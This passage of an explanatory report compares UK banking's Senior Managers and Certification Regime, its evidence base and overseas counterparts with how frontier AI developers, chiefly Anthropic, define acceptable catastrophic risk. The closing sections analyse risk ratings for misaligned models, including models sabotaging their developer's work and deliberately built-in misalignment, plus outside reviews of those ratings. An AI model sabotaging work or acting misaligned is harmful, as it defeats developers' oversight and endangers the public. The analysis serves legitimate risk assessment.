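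The offence has been in force since March 2016, and no prosecution under it is publicly known. Few UK banks have failed in that time, so the lack of prosecutions is weak evidence about whether prosecutors could win a case. But the offence's conditions are demanding enough that it would probably apply only to very reckless people.

### The plan to halve the burden

The government and both regulators now want to halve the regime's administrative burden. The first changes were modest. In April 2026 the FCA (2026) announced that when a senior manager leaves unexpectedly, a firm has 12 weeks to apply for approval of a replacement. Previously, it had to obtain approval within that time. Staff with overlapping roles no longer need a certificate for each, which reduces the number of certified roles by about 15%. Most of the changes took effect on April 24, and the reporting changes followed on July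 10, according to the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026).

The larger changes need legislation. In *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the Treasury proposed to remove the certification rules and the detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities from the statute book, and let the regulators decide what should replace them. For some senior posts, a bank would only have to notify the regulators of an appointment. The government introduced the Financial Services and Markets Bill in the House of Lords on May 19. It was still a bill in early November, when *The parliamentary bill that could speed up the FCA* (Salem and Borley, 2026) discussed its likely effects.

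The regulators have already proposed how they would use their new freedom. About 139,000 people would no longer need certificates, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026), but firms would still have to check that these people were suitable. The FCA estimates that the proposals would save firms £229.9 million a year, about 53% of what they spend on complying with the regime. The consultation closes on January 22, 2027, and the regulators hope to introduce the changes in the second half of that year, if Parliament passes the bill.

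The duty of responsibility would stay, including for managers whose appointment a bank had only notified to the regulators. But the regulators would have fewer chances to stop a bad appointment or hear about misconduct early, and the FCA acknowledges that this raises risk. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* are worried about notification for the same reason. The PRA's record of withdrawn applications suggests that they have a point. Some candidates a regulator would have stopped withdraw before it reaches a decision, so a high approval rate doesn't show that its review is a formality.

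### Australia, Ireland and Hong Kong

Other countries have copied parts of the regime. Australia's Financial Accountability Regime, which has covered banks since March 2024, relies more on pay and less on fines than the UK's does. A bank must generally defer at least 40% of a senior executive's bonus for at least four years, and reduce it if the executive fails in their duties. Regulators can disqualify the executive, but Australia's Parliament decided against personal fines for breaking these duties. Executives register with the regulators but do not need the kind of approval Britain requires, so Australia already has something like the notification system the UK is considering.

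Ireland's version, in force since July 2024, is closer to the UK's, with approval of senior posts, written responsibilities and a duty to take reasonable steps. But an Irish regulator can fine an individual no more than €1 million, while UK law sets no maximum. A capped fine may matter less to a very highly paid banker than losing their career.

Hong Kong's securities regulator took the lightest approach. Since 2017 it has required the firms it licenses to name a manager responsible for each core function, such as risk management or compliance, and to submit a chart of who reports to whom. It created no new legal duty for these managers, because it expected that knowing their names would make the existing law easier to enforce. This reform is much easier to introduce than the British one, but it gives the regulator no new powers.

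### What the regime depends on

The regulator could build a case against the chief risk officer because it already supervised the bank. It could demand the limit reports, and its staff knew the business well enough to understand them. Without a supervisor, her statement of responsibilities would have been an internal document that outsiders might see only after a lawsuit.

The regulator also controlled the bank's licence and her approval as a senior manager. A bank cannot operate without a licence, and a senior manager cannot do the job if the regulator suspends their approval. This gives supervisors influence even if they never impose a fine, because a bank that wants its next appointment approved has a reason to answer their questions properly.

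The reasonable steps test depends on broad agreement in the industry about what a competent person would do. Banks have monitored lending limits for decades, so an investigator can say with some confidence that a chief risk officer should report a large breach to the board. In a newer field, where experts disagree about which checks are adequate, a regulator that carries the burden of proof would find it much harder to show that someone had fallen short.

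Finally, the bank has to be able to take back some of the executive's pay. Bad loans can take years to cause losses, and by then a banker may have collected several bonuses for making them. If the bank defers part of a bonus, it can withhold that part when the harm appears before payment. After payment, it can reclaim the money only until its right to do so expires.

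## Did personal accountability change how bankers behave?

Most people who work under the SMCR think it has made senior bankers clearer about their duties and more careful in carrying them out. It is much harder to tell whether the regime has made banks less likely to suffer a disaster. The best evidence that personal liability reduces serious losses comes from nineteenth-century New England, where a banker could lose his own property if his bank failed, whether or not he was to blame.

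### Surveys of people inside the regime

In 2019, UK Finance, the trade association for British banks, ran an early survey of 60 senior managers at 25 institutions with the law firm Ashurst. UK Finance concluded that the regime had produced "a meaningful and tangible change in culture, behaviour and attitudes towards risk," according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq. It found less evidence of change among other staff. The result is not surprising, because the senior managers were describing their own conduct to their trade association.

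For its 2020 evaluation, the Prudential Regulation Authority surveyed 140 banks and insurers, and 120 replied. Of those who responded, 94% of senior managers and 96% of the teams that ran the regime inside each firm thought it had meaningfully improved the industry's behaviour. Fewer senior managers (83%) saw an improvement in their own working practices and those of their immediate colleagues, while 14% saw no change.

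The PRA itself advised caution about the survey because it was a regulator questioning the firms it regulates. Banks may have been reluctant to tell their supervisor that the regime had achieved nothing. One part of the survey went to the senior manager in charge of introducing the regime at each firm, and the other to the team that ran it. These respondents knew more about the regime than anyone else at the firm, but they were also assessing their own work.

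The firms' answers about particular areas are more informative than the headline figures, because they vary so much:

| Area | Firms that reported a positive effect |
|---|---|
| Handovers between senior staff | 94% |
| Compliance and ethics training | 85% |
| Clarity of board responsibilities | 79% |
| Culture | 71% |
| Misconduct reporting | 61% |
| Whistleblowing procedures | 47% |

Firms reported the most improvement in things they could fix with a document or a training course, and less in how staff report wrongdoing. This suggests they weren't only trying to please the PRA, since they could have claimed improvement in everything. Reporting of wrongdoing may have improved less because some firms already had good whistleblowing procedures. But better handover notes would have done little about Archegos, where the warnings never reached senior management.

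The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, surveyed ordinary employees, who had less reason to overstate the regime's benefits. Each year it asked staff at its member firms whether senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The PRA reports that 58% agreed in 2016 and 66% in 2019. Part of this modest improvement may reflect a change in who answered, because the survey included a wider group of employees over time. The survey also had no comparison group of banks outside the regime.

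People's answers can also depend on what they expect to happen next. In the PRA's 2020 survey, 86% of firms rated the certification rules as mostly or always effective at improving the behaviour of staff below senior manager level. Five years later, the Treasury asked whether to remove those rules from legislation. According to the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), a significant majority of respondents were in favour, and several said that the certificate had become a formality. Firms may have changed their minds with experience, but they also had reason to praise the rules to their supervisor and to criticize them to a government offering to remove them.

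### Misconduct reports and pay cuts

Firms' disciplinary actions are better evidence than their statements. A firm must notify the regulators when it formally warns, suspends or dismisses someone, or cuts their pay, for breaking a conduct rule. In the regime's first four and a half years, the Prudential Regulation Authority received 16 notifications about senior managers and 104 about certified staff. There were about 7,850 senior posts, so the rate for senior managers was about one notification for every 2,200 years served.

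The PRA called this number modest, although it admitted that it is hard to say what the right number would be. Perhaps very few senior managers broke the rules, but firms cut pay much more often than this. Between 2014 and 2018, they reported nearly 400 serious risk events for which they had reduced the bonus of someone responsible. Some of these events happened before the regime began, and a person can lose a bonus for poor performance without breaking a conduct rule. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that firms sometimes punished a failure without classing it as misconduct, which they would have had to report.

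The PRA found no clear sign that pay cuts had become larger or more frequent under the SMCR. Firms told the PRA that they considered a manager's listed responsibilities when setting bonuses, but usually as one of many items on a scorecard.

In a 2019 internal survey, about 70% of the PRA's supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. Their answers probably reflect everyday dealings with banks more than formal penalties, which were extremely rare.

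### Fines and bans

*SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years* (Sheen) used a freedom of information request to report that the FCA had opened 34 investigations under the regime since 2016 and brought one successful case. The PRA had opened investigations into 26 individuals by late 2020, but the cases it had finished mostly concerned breaches of the older rules. In January 2023, *Reforming Bank Culture* (Hickman, 2023) still counted only one penalty. If the number of senior posts stayed near 7,850, that was one penalty in more than 50,000 years of combined service.

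In 2018, two regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. Hickman considers the fine inadequate because it was only a fraction of Staley's annual earnings.

The next case, against Carlos Abarca, is closer to what Parliament had in mind. Abarca was the chief information officer of TSB, which moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system in April 2018. The move went badly wrong, and many customers could not use their accounts. A sister company had supplied the system and told TSB that it was ready. In April 2023 the PRA fined Abarca £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed this supplier properly and had enough assurance that it was ready. The regulators had already fined TSB £48.65 million. The penalty on Abarca was small and came five years after the failure, but it showed other managers that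 relying on a supplier's assurances without testing them properly does not count as taking reasonable steps.

Staley's second case was about his friendship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Staley had approved a letter from Barclays to the FCA claiming that the two men were not close, but in emails he had called Epstein one of his "most cherished" friends. The FCA decided to ban Staley from senior posts in the industry and fine him £1.8 million. In June 2025 an independent tribunal agreed that he had acted recklessly and upheld the ban, but cut the fine to £1.1 million (FCA, 2025). Barclays had already refused to release deferred shares that Staley might otherwise have received.

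The tribunal's reasoning showed that the more of a banker's pay a bank cancels, the smaller the FCA's fine becomes, because the FCA bases the fine partly on the person's income. In June 2026 the FCA proposed to stop counting bonuses that it knows a person will not receive. It also wants a clear right to increase any fine that would be too small to deter someone with that person's income or wealth (Umesh, 2026, *FCA seeks stronger powers to raise fines on individuals*).

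Only Abarca's case concerned a risk that a senior manager had failed to control. The regulators punished Staley for how he treated a whistleblower and for misleading them. All three cases rested on the conduct rules, and none tested the duty of responsibility.

One explanation for the small number of cases is that the regulators have been too timid. Hickman (2022) argued in *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?* that "inconsistent messaging and irresolute application" were holding back a well-designed set of rules. She worries that the FCA will not deter a banker who stands to make a lot of money from a risky decision. However, the FCA issued 30 final notices and secured 17 criminal convictions across all its work in 2025/26, so the shortage of cases does not come from a general reluctance to act.

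The other explanation for the small number of cases is that managers fix problems early because they know they will have to answer for them. Hickman herself raises this possibility, and the PRA describes the SMCR as mainly a tool for supervisors.

The number of fines doesn't show whether the regime changed bankers' behavior, because there would be few fines whether it prevented nearly all misconduct or ignored nearly all of it. The number of investigations is slightly more informative. Regulators opened dozens, presumably because they saw some conduct that worried them, which suggests that the regime hadn't prevented nearly all misconduct. But the totals don't show whether an investigation was closed because the manager had taken reasonable steps or because the regulator couldn't prove otherwise.

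### What managers do differently

Hickman and Brener (2025), in *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context*, interviewed people who had implemented the regime or were personally subject to it. All of them appeared to agree that accountability and the quality of documentation had improved, but they were divided over culture and professionalism. They said that firms had worked intensely in 2016 to make the regime work, but that the regulators' attention had since moved on. They did not seem much troubled by the lack of fines, except for the signal it sent.

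*Accountability in UK Financial Services* (Hickman and Brener, 2024), an earlier summary of the same research, reports that some interviewees saw managers making decisions more conscientiously. Others described managers who consulted lawyers and avoided risks to protect themselves. Interviewees found the PRA consistently engaged but criticized the FCA for having too few staff and too little expertise.

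The evidence from Australia is similar. Its first version of the regime covered the largest banks from July 2018 and smaller ones a year later. Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh (2023), in *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, drew on a survey and 41 interviews at 15 organisations. Interviewees described clearer responsibilities and more diligent executives. Hickman and Brener also mention some success in changing the culture of Australian banks, along with complaints about paperwork and fear similar to those in Britain.

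A manager who has to write down why she accepted a risk may notice that her reasons are poor, and an investigator can later see what she knew. But a manager can also fill a file with emails that would look good in an investigation, without reducing the risk. The interviews do not show how much of the new documentation was written only to look good.

Half of the firms in the PRA's 2020 survey thought the regime had made the industry more risk-averse. The regime was designed after a banking crisis and was supposed to stop some risks. But the survey did not separate useful caution, such as turning down a large loan to a company that probably can't repay it, from harmful caution, such as refusing to approve a sensible new product because nobody wants to sign off on it. Some firms blamed part of the extra caution on uncertainty about how much they had to document, which clearer guidance might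 have helped with. Few firms thought decisions were going too far up the hierarchy, and 93% said people were making them at the right level.

The regime mostly didn't scare good candidates away from senior posts, although many people had expected it to before it began. In the PRA's survey, 83% of firms said it had not made any post hard to fill. Some of the others had trouble finding heads of operations and chief risk officers, whose responsibilities are particularly broad, and a few thought that fewer people wanted to be non-executive directors. Hickman and Brener's interviewees did not support the claim that candidates were demanding "danger money" to accept senior roles. Both groups worked in or around the industry, though, and neither would have included people who had decided never to apply for a senior banking post. Firms told the PRA that recruiting from outside finance, especially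 from technology, was harder, although they attributed this partly to strong demand for those skills.

References have been less successful than the regime's designers hoped. One reason is that a former employee may sue over a damaging reference. Hickman and Brener's interviewees described firms that kept their wording vague or noncommittal because of this risk. In the PRA's survey, 85% of firms said that the references they received were mostly or always good enough to assess a candidate, but a reference that leaves out misconduct may look adequate to the firm that receives it.

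### New England bankers and their wives' property

Testing whether liability itself reduces risk requires comparing bankers who differ in how much they could lose but are otherwise alike. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2018) identifies such bankers in New England from 1867 to 1880.

Shareholders of national banks, which the federal government regulated, had double liability. If a bank failed and could not repay its creditors, a shareholder could lose the original investment and then have to pay up to the same amount again. A bank's president usually owned a large part of its shares, so he stood to lose a lot.

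How much a bank president could lose in practice also depended on when he had married. Under common law, a woman's property passed to her husband on marriage, and the bank's creditors could then take it. Starting in the 1840s, the New England states passed laws that let newly married women keep their property. A president who had married before his state changed the law therefore risked everything his family owned, while creditors could not take the separate property of a wife he married afterwards.

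Suppose a bank president owns $20,000 of his bank's shares and $5,000 of other property. If the bank fails, his shares become worthless and he owes another $20,000.

| Wife's property | Family's loss if they married before the law | Family's loss if they married after it |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $40,000 | $25,000 |
| $2,000 | $27,000 | $25,000 |

The new law saves the bank president's family $15,000 if his wife was rich, but only $2,000 if she had little. So if liability affects how bankers behave, the date of the marriage should matter most for presidents with wealthy wives.

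Presidents who married after the law changed were usually younger than those who married before, and younger bankers might take more risks anyway, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. But because states changed their laws at different times, a 50-year-old who had married at 25 could be fully exposed in one state and partly protected in another. This allowed Koudijs and colleagues to separate the effect of liability from the effects of a president's age, his age at first marriage and his state. They also used widowers who had remarried after the law changed, since the death of a first wife had nothing to do with how a man ran his bank.

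Presidents who married after the change ran riskier banks. Their banks had more debt relative to capital, and were more likely to break the lending rules and to keep renewing loans that borrowers could not repay. These banks also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. As expected from the example, the effect was strongest among presidents whose wives came from relatively wealthy families.

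Three banks in Providence, Rhode Island, illustrate how this could happen. Their presidents had all married after the law changed, and each bank lent very large sums to the same textile manufacturer, A. & W. Sprague. National banks could not make unsecured personal loans of more than 10% of their paid-in capital to one borrower, but these banks had recorded the loans as safe commercial paper, which the limit did not cover. This was discovered only after the panic of 1873, when Sprague went bankrupt. The three presidents lost their jobs, but nobody took them to court. Their banks had avoided a risk limit by misclassifying loans, much as JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank later avoided theirs by changing how they measured risk.

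Liability could also have made bankers so cautious that they turned down good projects. Koudijs and colleagues looked for this in records of about 1,000 manufacturing firms from 1870. Firms were more likely to have installed steam engines, which were expensive, in counties with more bank capital. Whether the presidents who managed that capital had married before or after the law made no difference. Data on one technology in one census year can't rule out every harm from caution, but they are better evidence than a senior manager's impression that colleagues have become more careful.

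This is the strongest evidence that a banker's personal stake affects how much risk the bank takes, because it covers actual losses in a severe depression and few men would have chosen their wedding date based on the risk of bank failure. Koudijs and colleagues cite two other studies with similar findings. In an experiment by Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015), loan officers with more to lose from bad loans screened applicants more thoroughly and made safer choices. In South Korea, Schoenherr found that managers took more risks after a change in the law allowed them to keep their jobs in a bankruptcy.

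But a New England president owed the money if his bank failed, without anyone having to prove he had been careless, whereas under the SMCR a senior manager who took reasonable steps owes nothing, however much the bank loses. The sums were also far larger relative to the person's wealth. A New England president could lose most of what his family owned, while the regulators fined Staley, in his first case, a fraction of a year's pay. A modern banker also loses deferred bonuses, the value of any shares and perhaps a career, so the gap is smaller than it looks from the fines alone.

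There was no deposit insurance at the time, and New England's banks were too small to expect a rescue. Koudijs and colleagues see this as an advantage because it lets them isolate the effect of the president's own liability. Personal liability could do even more good today, when insured depositors have less reason to watch what a bank is doing. Or it could do less, because lending at a very large modern bank depends on the decisions of hundreds of people, and one person's fear of loss affects it less directly.

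### Signing the accounts in the United States

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and finance chief of every US-listed company to personally certify its accounts. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. This duty is narrower and simpler than the SMCR's because it covers one document rather than the management of an entire area of a bank.

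In the summer of 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, also ordered the heads of almost 950 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found that share prices hardly reacted to the certifications. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) looked only at banks and found that their shares rose. Outsiders find it hard to judge the quality of a bank's loans, so investors may learn more from a chief executive's personal assurance at a bank than at, say, a supermarket chain.

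Share prices reflect what investors believed, but executives may not have changed their behaviour. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) studied behaviour more directly. Companies can make their profits look better by adjusting accounting estimates, for example by assuming that more customers will pay their bills. This became less common after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Over the same period, companies made more use of real business decisions to improve reported profits, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward, which executives can do and still sign the accounts honestly.

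The signature may not have caused either change, because the act changed many other things at the same time and the scandals had made auditors and investors more suspicious. If the signature did cause them, executives became more careful about what they had signed for and moved the problem to areas it didn't cover. Archegos did something similar when it moved its bets into swaps.

### The end of the UK bonus cap

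Bankers' decisions depend on what they can gain as well as what they can lose. From 2014 the European Union limited bankers' bonuses to 100% of their fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders agreed. The UK kept the cap after leaving the EU but removed it in October 2023. In *Deregulating Banker Pay*, De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues (2026) compared UK banks with EU banks, which still had the cap, before and after the change.

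Total pay for top managers at UK banks rose by 18.7% relative to their EU peers. Their variable pay rose by 32.1%, while their fixed pay fell by 15.4%. The banks that had relied most on bonuses in 2013 returned to them most strongly, even after almost a decade under the bonus cap.

The measures of tail risk did not rise. These included the size of the worst falls in the banks' share prices and the cost of insuring against default on their debts. But UK banks took on more debt relative to their capital, and their shares became more sensitive to the market as a whole. Their betas, which measure this sensitivity, rose by about 0.3 after the government first announced its plan in 2022, and by about 0.2 after the formal decision a year later, or 15% to 22% of the average beta. A rise of 0.3 means that when the market falls by 10%, a bank's shares tend to fall by about three percentage points more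 than before.

The SMCR applied to UK banks both before and after the bonus cap was removed, so this study can't measure the regime's effect. It suggests that making senior managers personally accountable does not cancel out the incentives in their pay, because their banks still took on more of some kinds of risk once larger bonuses were possible.

The SMCR may not be the reason tail risk didn't rise. De Angelis and colleagues suggest that tighter rules on capital and liquidity may explain it, or that tail risk takes time to appear. They found weak signs that the cost of insuring UK banks' debts was starting to rise in early 2025. Two years of data after a change in bonuses is also a short time to look for rare losses.

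### Why the regime itself remains untested

No published study appears to have compared banks under the SMCR with similar banks outside it. This is difficult partly because the regime began for all UK banks on the same day in March 2016. The obvious comparison is with banks in other countries, but the UK voted to leave the European Union three months later, and the effects of that vote on British banks would be hard to separate from those of the regime.

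UK banks had also become safer for other reasons. By 2019 they held ten times as much of the highest-quality capital as before the crisis, and twice as many assets they could quickly turn into cash, according to UK Finance's *SMCR*. It is therefore hard to tell how much of any fall in dangerous risk-taking came from naming senior managers.

The choice of control group can even determine whether a study finds an effect. De Angelis and colleagues describe a study by Kleymenova and Tuna of the UK's 2010 code on bankers' pay, which required banks to defer part of each bonus. Compared with other British companies, UK banks contributed less to the risk of the whole financial system after the code took effect. The effect disappears when UK banks are compared with banks in the EU or the US, which were facing new rules of their own.

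Researchers might get better evidence by comparing firms that were already covered with firms that were still waiting. The UK extended the regime to insurers at the end of 2018 and to most other financial firms a year later, and Australia covered its largest banks a year before the smaller ones. However, the insurers already had a similar regime for their most senior people, and the pandemic began only months after the last British extension. Such a study would probably have to look at frequent events, such as customer complaints, late reports to regulators or breaches of internal limits.

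Ten years without a large UK bank failure would be only weak evidence that the SMCR prevents failures. Suppose that without the regime one large bank would fail every 20 years on average, and that the regime halves this rate. The chance of ten years with no failure would be 61% without the regime and 78% with it, which is only about 1.3 times as high.

The evidence on the SMCR and its Australian counterpart covers behaviour that colleagues and supervisors can see every week. It is reasonably good on whether managers know what they are responsible for and keep proper records, and somewhat weaker on whether they are more diligent, because that evidence is mostly self-reported. It doesn't cover rare, extreme losses. The New England study does cover a severe depression, but its bankers faced automatic losses on a scale that neither the UK nor Australia imposes on executives today.

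## How much catastrophic risk do AI companies say they will accept?

Nobody can hold an executive to a risk limit that the company has never written down, and most frontier AI developers describe acceptable risk in words rather than numbers. Anthropic wants a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely, and OpenAI wants safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. xAI publishes numbers, but they are maximum test scores rather than limits on catastrophic risk itself.

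### Anthropic's first promise

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. It relied on capability thresholds rather than expressing "acceptable" as a probability.

The first version of the policy also set numerical requirements for testing. Anthropic had to test its models every three months, and the tests had to give enough warning to leave a sixfold margin of computing power before a model became dangerous. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that in the first year it finished one round of tests three days late, and that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the margin. The next version, in October 2024, allowed six months between tests and dropped the sixfold figure. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had led its teams to test often rather than well, and that nobody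 could yet calculate the right margin with confidence.

When a company relaxes a rule just after breaking it, outsiders have less reason to expect it to follow the next one, though a three-day breach is trivial and a rushed test can be worse than a late one.

The thresholds were also becoming harder to apply. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy that set the threshold.

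### What a "strong argument" has to show

Version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as the current policy on December 2, 2026, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The standard for acceptable risk is in the recommendations for the industry. A developer whose models reach one of four capability thresholds should make a strong argument about the harm that could follow:

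- If models can help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, the developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.
- If models can replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind, the argument has to cover well-funded groups too.
- If a company relies heavily on models that could sabotage its work, the developer should argue that they will not do so in a way that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely.
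- If models can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, the argument has to cover attackers backed by the most powerful states, malicious employees (the chief executive included) and the models themselves.

Anthropic uses "catastrophic" to mean threats to humanity's existence or to the stability of global systems. An accident that killed 60 people would fall well short of that definition, although it would meet California's.

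The words "significantly" and "substantially" appear where a bank would use a number. Suppose that without AI the chance of a biological attack that kills a million people is 1 in 1,000 per year, and that a new model raises it to 1.2 in 1,000. One analyst could correctly apply Anthropic's standard and call the increase insignificant because the chance is still close to 1 in 1,000, while another could just as correctly call it significant because the risk has risen by a fifth and expected deaths by 200 a year.

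Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and writes that the best solution is probably for outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate. It used to specify the safeguards it would need at future levels of AI capability, but came to think such lists were too rigid. That is reasonable in a field that changes every few months. Without a list to check, though, an investigator has to judge how strong the company's argument is, and other readers may judge it differently.

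### Why Anthropic made its plans depend on competitors

Anthropic will not promise to meet the industry standard by itself, because it sees a collective action problem. The public faces the combined risk from every developer. If one careful company stopped to build better safeguards while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

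Whether one developer's pause reduces the total risk depends on how its competitors respond. Suppose a careful developer's models add 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and a careless rival's add 3, for a total of about 4. If the careful developer stops, its point disappears, but some of its customers and staff move to the rival, which can then build stronger models sooner. The pause reduces the total risk if the rival's share rises to 3.5 points, but increases it if that share rises to 4.5. Anthropic's policy includes no estimate of which outcome is more likely.

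Every developer can also make the same argument. Ten companies could each truthfully show that their own models add little to a risk the other nine have already created, and nothing would limit the total risk. Bank regulators avoid this problem by setting minimum capital for each bank, regardless of whether a competitor would have made the same loans.

Under its own conditions, Anthropic must admit when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. If it justifies going ahead partly by pointing to competitors, it must publish how its safeguards compare with theirs, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

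It has also made two promises to delay. They apply only to models that cross the threshold for automating AI research:

1. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold back its own until it can make the strong argument, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
2. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make the strong argument, it will hold back until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

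Neither promise covers the case the collective-action argument describes, in which Anthropic is level with several competitors and one of them is careless. This case is likely in a close race. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it has not committed to do so.

The change upset people who had taken the earlier policy as a promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken commitments on which many people had based important decisions. GovAI worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies, but on balance it preferred a company that is honest about its constraints to one whose policy contains promises it will not keep. Both views can be right, because the old promise was probably not credible once competitors had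 caught up, but people who joined or supported Anthropic because of it had no way of knowing that.

Anthropic can still pause when no rule requires it to, and in November 2026 it delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to work on safety and security. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The delay sets Anthropic back in its race with competitors. But its leaders decide when to end the delay, based on whether they are satisfied, and no outsider could establish that they had ended it too soon.

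### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. On its policy page, it says these reports "quantify risk", but it gives the overall ratings in words. In February 2026, it rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In April, it rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for its earlier models. In August, it raised the rating for misalignment to "low".

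Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models it had on July 15, including Model 2, which it used only internally. The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains how Anthropic arrived at its risk rating. Anthropic defines risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour that remains after safeguards. It divides misalignment into types and, for each one, considers the chance that it exists, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

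| Type of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if it does | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown, and present in many situations | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, and present only in particular situations | Low, for chance and harm together | Rated with the chance | Low |

The three quantities in each row are meant to be multiplied, which is a sound way to build an estimate, but they are given in words, which can't be multiplied. In the second row, if the harm would be a full catastrophe, and "very low" means 1 in 100 and "somewhat low" means 3 in 10, the chance of catastrophe is 3 in 1,000. If the terms mean 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10, it is 1 in 100,000. Both readings are natural, and the first gives a chance 300 times as high as the second.

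Some organisations define the words they use for probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for the world's governments, uses "very unlikely" for any probability up to 10%. That scale is sensible for rainfall, but it would also label a 9% chance of a global catastrophe "very unlikely", and that risk would be extremely high. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, Mowshowitz found no strict definition separating "very low", "low" and "medium", and was inclined to call the risk "medium" on the same evidence.

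According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low" but chose "low" because recent security incidents had made it less certain. He noticed that it could hardly have chosen a lower rating, because it had separately rated the risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model as "low", and a total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts. A total rated lower than one of its parts would be much easier to miss in 186 pages of prose than in a table of numbers.

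The ratings can also change. In August, Anthropic revised one of its February ratings from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company also disclosed running 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without those filters. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but anyone who relied on the February rating was relying partly on safeguards that were not fully switched on.

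The rating for Model 2 was also less certain than earlier ones. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in its models' abilities.

Outsiders have checked some of these judgements. METR reviewed the August chapter on misalignment using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, although the reviewers made no redactions and did not change their conclusions. METR had much more access when it examined the chapter on automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic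 risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### The threshold for automated research

The threshold in that disagreement is the closest Anthropic comes to a numerical limit. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible cause.

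Anthropic measures progress by how much more computing power developers would have needed to get the same improvement without better methods. In its example, three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient produce a ninefold gain in a year. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' gains in one, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

On July 8, 2026, a week before the date the August report covers, Anthropic narrowed this definition so that a model crosses the threshold only if the overall pace of AI progress rises. For example, progress might have been about to slow from a ninefold to a fivefold gain a year because the easy discoveries had run out. If AI systems doing research kept it at ninefold, they would be making an enormous difference, but the model would not cross the threshold. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway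 acceleration, and that a steady pace gives less reason to expect it.

The reason is fair, and Anthropic publicly recorded the change. But crossing the threshold would have triggered obligations, including an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report and the two promises to delay. Mowshowitz expects companies to rewrite a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way they consider harmless, but he wants them to honour the original. Such a change needs independent approval for the same reason JPMorgan's new risk model did.

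One test gave a more definite result. Anthropic gave its models technical problems that its own staff had solved and counted how often they found the cause, leaving out problems that Mythos Preview already solved reliably. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic judged that a model able to replace its researchers would score about 85%. Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. From these figures, outsiders can at least see how close the models are to the limit and how fast they are approaching it.

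### OpenAI's two thresholds, and the model it shelved

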